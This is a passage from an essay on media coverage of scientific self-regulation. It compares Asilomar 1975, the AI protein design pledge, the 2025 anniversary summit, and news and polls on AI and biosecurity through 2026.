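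A workshop the next day produced the closest thing to an update. In *Responsible Biodesign Workshop*, Rivera, Hanke and colleagues (2025) recommended actions for scientists, policy staff and funders, including screening that would still work on AI-designed sequences. A new protein can be harmful without closely resembling any known toxin. Ian Haydon, one of the twelve contributors, had written the text that the university adapted for its 2024 press release.

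Nobody seems to have published a report on whether the signatories have kept their promises. A reporter could have written one by asking 20 of them which DNA suppliers they used and whether they had held back any software because of its risks. During the moratorium, compliance was at least watched by other scientists, who knew which experiments their rivals were not supposed to be doing.

### The anniversary summit

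Reporters had much better access to The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology, a summit held at the old conference centre from 23 to 26 February 2025. Luis Campos, a historian at Rice University, and Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, organised it with the Science History Institute in Philadelphia. About 300 people attended, and AI in biotechnology was one of five themes.

Matthew Cobb took part in the meeting as both a contributor and an observer. In *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Cobb, 2025), he recalls that journalists from *Science*, *Nature*, *The Economist*, *The New York Times* and *The New Yorker* were there. He also says that preparatory meetings in Houston, Paris and New York covered the media's role in 1975, among other subjects, so the organisers had the opportunity to consider the terms of press access.

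Stevens and Newman described the summit's terms for journalists four days before it opened. Journalists had to register and identify themselves. The organisers encouraged them not to publish anything until the summit ended, and participants could declare any working discussion off the record. Stevens and Newman sit on the board of a group critical of biotechnology, and the organisers may have put the rules more gently. But the description is specific, and nobody appears to have disputed it.

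If this account is right, the terms were looser than the 1975 filing rule in that reporters were only asked to wait, so a reporter with urgent news could presumably have sent it. They were also stricter, because an off-the-record discussion normally stays unreported for good, while the filing rule had only delayed stories. Under these terms, the virologists at Asilomar could have kept their first report out of the newspapers altogether, and Michael Rogers might have had to leave out some of his best scenes.

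The organisers' reasons are not clear. They probably wanted frank discussion, as Berg's committee had, and some participants had more to fear from publicity than molecular biologists did in 1975. They knew what critics thought of closed meetings. *The spirit of Asilomar lives on 50 years later*, a notice from the local television station KION, quotes a statement in which they asked whether the original conference had been responsible self-governance or "closed-door scheming by elites".

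The organisers also let the public see part of the event. On the first afternoon, anyone could reserve a free place in the chapel for a lecture, a dance performance and discussions with historians and witnesses from 1975. Tours of the grounds followed on the next two afternoons. Local people could learn a good deal about the old conference, but only participants could hear the discussions of AI at the new one. Stevens and Newman called the arrangement public relations. That is a little harsh, since the organisers of 1975 had offered the neighbours nothing, but the arrangement still gave the press and public access to a discussion without letting the public take part in it.

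### Critics inside and outside

On the second day of the summit, campaigners rejected it as "a closed-door event of screened participants". GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) reports that 49 organisations and 41 individuals had signed their statement, and that several scientists critical of biotechnology had applied to attend but were not admitted. In *The Asilomar 2025 conference, a pipe dream*, Bossu (2025) also wrote that the 1975 and 2025 meetings both took place behind closed doors, but listed journalists among those present at each. Senator Kennedy had used "private" similarly.

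The organisers admitted some critics. Cobb met several from Europe and the United States, and Naomi Kosmehl of the campaign group Save Our Seeds attended on a grant as one of the summit's young "Next Generation Leaders". Kosmehl could attend as a junior critic and write about what she heard, whereas Berg's committee had turned down Jonathan Beckwith's junior substitute in 1975.

*The new "Spirit of Asilomar"* (Kosmehl, 2025) gives the fullest description of the disagreements about AI. Some participants thought it was hype and were reluctant to use it. Others already used it and worried that "bad actors" would use their open tools to make pathogens. Some saw no new risks, and a small group opposed any regulation. When someone suggested refusing money from the US military's research agency, people laughed politely, and one replied, "Then we wouldn't have any projects left."

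Kosmehl wants to show that biotechnologists cannot govern themselves, and she probably remembered the remarks that suited that aim. Her account is hard to check because she names none of the speakers, but some of it matches the organisers' account. She writes that only two of four planned AI working groups took place, and Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* describes two, one on governance and one on access to data.

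Rice's article also explains why data access was difficult. Evo 2's developers left viruses known to infect humans out of the genomes used to train the AI model, but this safeguard depended on other people choosing not to add such data back. Within a month of the model's publication, a user had done so and posted the altered model online.

### Twenty-seven documents and no vote

The summit led to 27 published documents, called "entreaties", rather than a single statement. Participants drafted and revised them over the following three months, and the organisers published any that at least a tenth of the attendees endorsed. This let people with very different views put their positions on record, and two entreaties on conservation set out the arguments on both sides. But the rule took no account of opposition, so a document that 30 people endorsed would have been published even if 200 others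 thought it foolish.

Cobb calls the entreaty on AI the most detailed. It proposed sorting biological AI models and data into tiers, with stricter access for riskier ones, modelled on the laboratory safety levels that grew out of the 1975 conference. It also proposed confidential logs of DNA orders, much as Baker and Church had a year earlier. Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan, who helped lead the work on the entreaty, had told NPR that researchers should not be the only people with a say in how science moves forward.

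That interview was part of the little national coverage that can be dated to the summit itself. *Scientists to meet 50 years after conference that set limits* (Greenfieldboyce, 2025) previewed the event on the radio on 24 February. Greenfieldboyce's longer article, which Connecticut Public carried that week, did not mention AI. It discussed "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules, which might escape immune defences. Her sources described what they planned to discuss, so publishing during the summit did not test the request to wait.

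*Nature* ran Cobb's *Money and murder* (2025), an essay on the 1975 conference, six days before the summit. It is unclear what, if anything, the five outlets that sent journalists to the summit published about its AI sessions in the month after it. Accounts that discuss those sessions came later, with Kosmehl's in May, an article by Rice in June, and an essay by Cobb in September.

Several participants were thinking about how the public saw them. Kosmehl wrote that the common theme of the week was the public's lack of trust in biotechnology, and that some working groups turned into discussions of how to lobby ministers with success stories. Although journalists had been invited, *On Trust* (Kong 2025), one of the entreaties, described the participants as "our own collective bubble of some 300".

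The three meetings compare as follows. The middle column covers the Seattle meeting, with the pledge's launch shown separately where it matters.

| | Asilomar, February 1975 | Seattle, October 2023 | Anniversary summit, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporters present | 16 named; other counts are 18 and 21 | Unknown; none named | From at least five outlets; number unknown |
| Filing terms | No stories until the end | Unknown | Encouraged to wait; some sessions could be off the record, according to critics |
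| Recording | Official tapes; reporters could record but not broadcast | Unknown | Unknown |
| Visible dissent | Open quarrels; four or five votes against | None published | Outside statement by 49 organisations; critical accounts by participants; no vote |
| Coverage within a month | National dailies, *Science News* and a newsweekly; full count unknown | Meeting: unknown. Pledge, after its launch in March 2024: at least eight outlets | NPR and local television; full count unknown |

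The pledge made headlines on at least three continents, although no reporter is known to have seen any of the discussion behind it. Editors got a short document that had famous signatories and raised a frightening possibility, all on one day. The summit ran for four days, with parallel sessions and documents promised for later. Cobb, who was there throughout, thought too much was going on for any one person to capture, whereas a reporter at Asilomar in 1975 could sit in one room and wait for the vote.

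The 1975 conference also left better evidence of its arguments. In 2025, visitors to the chapel could listen to recently released tapes of the debates, and Cobb recounts James Watson heckling, with an expletive, that nobody could even measure the risks. Unless someone recorded the Seattle meeting, historians of the protein design pledge will have to rely on participants' own accounts.

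## What news about AI and biology has covered, 2024–2026

The protein design pledge was in the general news for about a week in March 2024. Since then, pledges on AI biodesign (the use of AI to design proteins, genomes or other biological parts) have probably had little and scattered coverage, with reporters mostly mentioning them within wider stories about AI. The evidence for this is indirect, because nobody seems to have counted the stories.

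### Studies of AI news

The closest thing to a count is probably Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos's *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025). They collected online articles about AI from outlets in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024, a period that includes the pledge's launch. They used a language model to identify the harms each article described and sort them into seven categories. Among articles that described any harm, the share dealing with malicious use ranged from 31 per cent in the United States to 39 per cent in Australia.

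The category also includes disinformation, cyberattacks and manipulation, and there is no separate figure for biology. The researchers mention biological weapons only when comparing American outlets by political leaning. In left-leaning outlets, they found "very few instances" of stories about AI advising terrorists on such weapons. Right-leaning outlets wrote about misuse more often, but their worries included the government making AI "woke".

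The method would have missed most stories about the pledge anyway, because it picked out harms and the pledge was a promise to avoid harm. Allaham and colleagues also retrieved fewer than a fifth of the articles they had identified, partly because of paywalls. Subscription newspapers were therefore probably underrepresented, and one of them, *The New York Times*, did the most to spread news of the pledge.

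Two other studies suggest that news coverage may include biological risks in broader categories. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), existential risks, which would presumably include an engineered pandemic, appear in 6.7 per cent of the North American coverage, while broader risks to society appear in about half. According to *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), coverage became more concerned with danger after ChatGPT's release, and reporters more often mentioned "AI risks" without explaining which ones, so someone could read many such articles without learning that some of the risks involve proteins.

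These findings fit the idea that general AI news absorbed the subject. They are weaker evidence about whether the pledges received little coverage, because a study of general AI news isn't designed to find mentions of a document that 170 protein designers signed.

### Polls on AI and biology

No published poll seems to have asked people whether they have heard of the protein design pledge. Asking directly might not work well because some people claim to recognise anything a pollster names. To avoid this problem, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group concerned with public awareness of extinction risks, has since 2022 asked people to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century, and counted those who mention AI unprompted. A pollster could similarly ask what, if anything, stops scientists from using AI to make something dangerous, though very few people would probably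 mention a pledge.

The best hint about public awareness comes from a survey of more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe by the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that promotes responsible AI. Its release, *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), stressed people's fears that AI would make their lives worse, for instance by eroding relationships. But a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Survey reveals chasm between public and expert views of AI*, highlighted the more surprising result that respondents expected AI to do the most good in biosecurity and pandemic prevention.

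The post also suggests an innocent explanation, that the phrase covers both stopping engineered diseases and coping with the next covid-19. Most respondents probably had vaccines in mind. Even so, people who had read much about AI and biological weapons would surely have been less optimistic. Respondents with high incomes, who might be expected to follow such news more closely, were more optimistic than the rest.

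People do want rules when a pollster brings up the danger. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely American voters by the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation. Respondents preferred required review of advanced AI to voluntary review by 65 per cent to 22, and government-led standards to company-led ones by 62 to 24. When the institute described mandatory standards as preventing AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control, 78 per cent chose them and 8 per cent chose no regulation.

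People's preference for compulsory rules does not seem to depend on the frightening word "bioweapons", because the question that drew the least support for oversight, 59 per cent, also used it. That question asked about letting government experts test the most advanced models before release for dangers such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, according to the wording published by the AI Policy Institute (2026). However, the institute chose all the questions.

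These answers are bad news for scientific self-rule if people feel the same way about university biologists as they do about AI companies. The institute did not ask about biologists, and those who design proteins to treat diseases could well be more popular than the head of a technology company. Americans also seem fairly relaxed about AI in science. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), only 39.7 per cent agreed at least somewhat that AI in science would let people control nature in ways they shouldn't.

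### Warnings, products and results

After the pledge, much of the news about AI and biology came from AI companies. In April 2025 OpenAI concluded that its models were close to being able to substantially increase the likelihood of biological attacks, according to *How to solve AI biosecurity*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum. That July the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference that OpenAI kept issuing warnings, but "I think the world is not taking us seriously."

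Some reporters did take the subject seriously. Gross (2025) covered it in *AI is making it easier for bad actors to create biosecurity threats* for States Newsroom, an American network that reports on state politics. The Kiowa County Press, a local paper in rural Colorado, reprinted the article, including Altman's remark. But Gross focused on what criminals or terrorists might do with AI, and the warnings came from biosecurity experts and the head of a company that sold the technology.

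In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for biological research. Ars Technica's *OpenAI starts offering a biology-tuned LLM* (2026) drew on a press briefing in which the company's product lead explained which problems the model would solve for biologists. Reporters at such a briefing can ask about the finished product, but they don't hear the arguments inside the company over whether to release it, which would be the closest equivalent to what the sixteen reporters heard at Asilomar.

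Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) also treated the release as a product launch. Under the label "the other side", it mentioned that more than 100 scientists had called for tighter controls on the sensitive biological data that developers use to train AI. This is the clearest example of AI news using a call for restraint only to balance a story about something else. In July 1974, when eleven scientists asked their colleagues to wait, the request was a story in itself.

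A public letter in June 2026 got better coverage. Its signatories asked Congress to require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their orders and keep records of them. There were 69 signatories, according to a newsletter from the congressional commission on biotechnology (NSCEB, 2026), including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *The Wall Street Journal* had an exclusive, according to a comment by one signatory, Ben Brooks, reproduced in the Berkman Klein Center's *An Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026). The organisers at Asilomar had put all the reporters on the same footing, whereas an exclusive favours one newspaper but gives it a reason to run the story prominently.

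The famous executives dominated the coverage. Quartz (2026) opened with them, and so did *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* in *Fortune* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The *Fortune* article quotes only one interviewee, Josh Wentzel of the Foundation for American Innovation, one of the two think tanks that organised the letter. He called the proposal "bipartisan, concrete, achievable, and noncontroversial". A critic might have asked what the rules would cost a small DNA company, or whether AI companies were drawing attention to somebody else's product.

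The *Fortune* article reported that DNA companies already did some screening voluntarily, but it did not mention the protein design pledge, whose signatories had promised two years earlier to support such screening. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* lists David Baker, the pledge's most prominent supporter, among those who signed the letter. He was now asking Congress to require a safeguard that he and his colleagues had promised to support voluntarily. This was consistent with their promise to work with governments, but it was still a good occasion to ask him whether the pledge's signatories had kept their word and why promises were not enough.

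In August, Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) described a report from the research institute RAND that set out nine ways to reduce the danger. The article presented the risk as potentially catastrophic but manageable, a calmer view than many headlines gave. It was again about experts advising governments and companies.

Coverage of scientific results focused mostly on whether they worked. In September 2025, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute reported that they had used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. *MIT Technology Review* reported in its headline that such viruses were "here and already killing bacteria".

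The reports on OpenAI's protein designs in November 2026 began in much the same way. OpenAI had shown that its general-purpose model GPT-6.2 could design small proteins that bind to chosen targets, though specialised models supplied the amino acid sequences and helped pick which designs to test. A partner company tested 322 designs in the laboratory and found that 35 bound to their targets. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, put these numbers in the headline for a Pakistani technology site and warned that binding was a long way from a working drug. 凤凰网科技 (2026), the technology desk of the Chinese news site Ifeng, emphasised that the 10.9 per cent success rate was below the 19 per cent originally reported for RFdiffusion.

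The rival tool RFdiffusion comes from the laboratory of Baker, the pledge's leading supporter, so the reporters could easily have asked him for comment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* has headings on the experiments, the limitations and the next steps, but none on misuse. Reporters who followed the announcement closely would therefore have had little prompting to ask about misuse.

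The result also raises the question of how much of the field the pledge will cover in future. In March 2024 most people who could design a new protein with AI were specialists, and many of them signed, so the pledge covered a fair part of the field. If a general-purpose model can do the work, many future designers of proteins will never have been asked to sign anything. A story about that would have connected the pledge to the week's biggest AI news in protein design.

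### The warning about mirror life

Scientists who call for restraint can still get news coverage. On 12 December 2024, nine months after the pledge, Zimmer (2024) reported in *The New York Times* that 38 prominent biologists had issued a "dire warning". They feared that someone could build mirror-image bacteria within a few decades, and that these could cause an unstoppable pandemic or the collapse of whole ecosystems.

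The scientists had prepared for publicity. They published a commentary in *Science* and a 299-page technical report, and several of their institutions put out announcements. The J. Craig Venter Institute's *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from "mirror bacteria"* (2024) has the same date as Zimmer's article. The Sainsbury Laboratory's *TSL Scientists Advise on Plant Risks of "Mirror Bacteria"* gives a special address for press inquiries. The laboratory, a plant research centre in England, lists appearances by two of its scientists in the *Times* and the *Daily Mail* and on CNN, Channel 4 and Canadian radio.

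The pledge's launch had also involved famous scientists, a press release and a story in the *Times*, so neither publicity alone nor the fame of the people involved explains the difference. The 38 included George Church, who had written with Baker about the misuse of protein design, and Drew Endy, who would help organise the anniversary summit at Asilomar two months later.

The two groups gave nearly opposite messages. The protein designers had written that the benefits of their work far outweighed the potential for harm. Jonathan Jones of The Sainsbury Laboratory said of mirror bacteria that "the potential risks greatly outweigh any potential benefits". Editors can easily see why the second statement is news. It also leads to a specific request not to build mirror bacteria, whereas signatories to the pledge were asked to use their judgement.

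Some of the scientists were also giving up their own research. Common Dreams, an American news site, noted that Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had been working towards a mirror cell and changed course after studying the risks. In Think Global Health, two of the authors later wrote that the warning was rare because some of the group had spent years working towards the technology. Paul Berg had earned trust in the same way by shelving his tumour virus experiment. The protein designers promised to avoid research likely to cause overall harm, but no one has named an experiment that any of them dropped.

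Coverage of mirror life also lasted longer. National Public Radio covered it during the anniversary summit, and the J. Craig Venter Institute's *Risks of mirror bacteria* lists a *Financial Times* article from August 2025, eight months after the warning. The subject had the advantage that a reporter could explain it without bringing in other news about chatbots, jobs or share prices.

Cobb draws a related lesson from the summit, arguing that people should debate a technology before it is commercialized, as they have with mirror life, because large financial interests make it very hard to restrict later. No company was selling mirror bacteria in 2024, so there were no product launches to report. AI protein design already had customers, investors, and companies that announced results as they got them.

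Newspapers covered the 38 scientists' conclusions even though no reporter is known to have watched the scientists reach them. This counts against the idea that the pledge got little attention because the Seattle meeting was closed. A vivid danger and a clear request were enough to interest newspapers, as they had been in July 1974, when Berg's committee had also worked without outside observers.

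But this attention led to nothing like the hearings in Cambridge. Readers of the *Times* learned that scientists wanted to prohibit something, and most of them presumably agreed. Worried readers had no laboratory to inspect and no official to call, and the danger was at least a decade away.

### Buildings and ballots

Data centres, the large buildings that house the computers that run AI, have met much more local opposition. On 3 November 2026 Americans voted on local measures to restrict them, and in most places the measures passed.

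The opposition had been visible for months. In a February and March survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 49 per cent of Americans opposed new data centres in their area and 21 per cent supported them. Like the Harvard laboratory in 1976, a data centre is a building proposed near people who have not agreed to it. It usually needs permission from a local body, so opponents have a meeting to attend and a deadline for organising.

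The Annenberg Public Policy Center noted that people object to data centres for local reasons, such as energy costs. If a town blocked a data centre, the company could run the same AI model elsewhere, so the town would not have changed what any model could do with proteins. The votes are good evidence that a visible site attracts public participation, but little evidence of what voters think about AI and biology.

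Cambridge was unusual because the danger people feared was in the building itself, so a council with power over the building could control the danger. The steps of AI biodesign can happen in different places. A researcher may design a protein on a rented computer in one state, order the DNA from a company in another, and make the protein in a laboratory that has stood for decades. Local officials in any one of these places have little reason to hold a hearing about the whole process.

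Cambridge still has some control over the last step, because the city's ordinance covers recombinant DNA work, which includes putting DNA for an AI-designed protein into bacteria. A councillor who wanted to raise the subject could start by asking how many of the companies with permits use AI to design what they make. This would not require a new law.

Voters' attitudes to data centres also resemble what happened after those hearings, in that opponents may accept a project if they are offered conditions. The AI Policy Institute found that 57 per cent would ban a local data centre if the alternative was one built under no AI-specific rules. When the alternative came with safeguards, support for a ban fell to 38 per cent, and 47 per cent preferred to let it go ahead. In 1977 the Cambridge council likewise rejected a ban and allowed the research under extra rules.

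The lack of a site explains the absence of hearings better than it explains the thin news coverage, since mirror life had no site either and still drew coverage. Coverage has probably been thin mainly because the pledge, as far as outsiders can tell, has produced no events to report. The 1974 letter called for a conference, the conference produced rules, and the rules led universities to plan special laboratories. Each step gave reporters something to write about. The protein designers promised to review their commitments regularly, and a published review that named a broken promise would have been news.

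The number of statements hasn't helped either. Besides the protein design pledge, scientists and policy groups have produced the call for data controls, the 27 entreaties from the anniversary summit, the letter on DNA screening and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, developed with an international forum on AI and biology. Their signatories and requests differ, though some overlap. In 1974 a reporter could find out what the scientists were asking for by reading one letter.

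A shortage of science reporters is a weaker explanation, at least for national news. Zimmer, a veteran science writer, covered mirror life, and journalists from *Science*, *Nature* and *The New Yorker* went to the anniversary summit. The summit also shows that several days of press access don't guarantee much coverage of AI, especially when sessions run in parallel and no vote is planned. The decline of local newspapers probably matters more. The *Boston Phoenix*, which put Harvard's laboratory on its cover, closed in 2013.

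The Cambridge hearing can still attract attention. Luis Campos, the historian who organised the summit with Endy, wrote about the hearing for an issue of *Science* on 250 years of American science. Rice University's announcement, *From recombinant DNA to AI*, offers reporters interviews with Campos and quotes him as saying that people who read about recombinant DNA today "might have AI going through their heads". It opens with a protest sign from the council chamber, and a comparable opening would be hard to find in the history of the protein design pledge.

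### The case for less attention

The pledge may have got as much attention as it deserved. In December 2024 researchers from Stanford, MIT and elsewhere reviewed the evidence and concluded that current language models and biological design tools did "not pose an immediate risk". If they were right, editors in 2024 were sensible to prefer stories about jobs or elections.

This argument has weakened over time. *How to solve AI biosecurity* contrasts the review with OpenAI's change of mind four months later. By June 2026, The Decoder was reporting that AI systems outperformed virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures. Answering questions is not the same as doing laboratory work, but the review's conclusion was about 2024 models, and newspapers have had two years to return to the subject.

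CSET's *AI and Biorisk*, from a policy centre at Georgetown University, offers a better reason for restraint. It warns that attention to AI alone may distract from basic gaps in biosecurity that exist regardless of AI. For example, someone can order dangerous DNA without using AI to design it. On this view, the letter on DNA screening deserved more coverage than the pledge, because compulsory screening would apply to every order, including those from people who would never sign the pledge.

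Others may think that silence spares the field a panic. Victor McElheny believed that the 1974 letter had caused a great deal of ill-informed alarm, and Allan Mazur's work suggests that even balanced coverage of a technical dispute tends to help the opponents. Fiction can also cause alarm. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which considers how to mobilise the public over AI, credits the 1983 television film *The Day After* with making people more concerned about nuclear war. *The Andromeda Strain* may have had a similar effect on Barbara Ackermann in Cambridge. A good film about a designed protein, though probably not very accurate, might do more than any number of pledges to bring the subject to a city council.

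Cambridge's experience suggests that a panic does less damage than researchers feared. Despite the talk of monsters, the city allowed most of the research after seven months.

The protein designers have been spared all that, but they also haven't been able to find out whether the public would accept their promises, because most people don't know they made any. If a designed protein ever hurts someone, many readers will first learn of the pledge from coverage of the accident.
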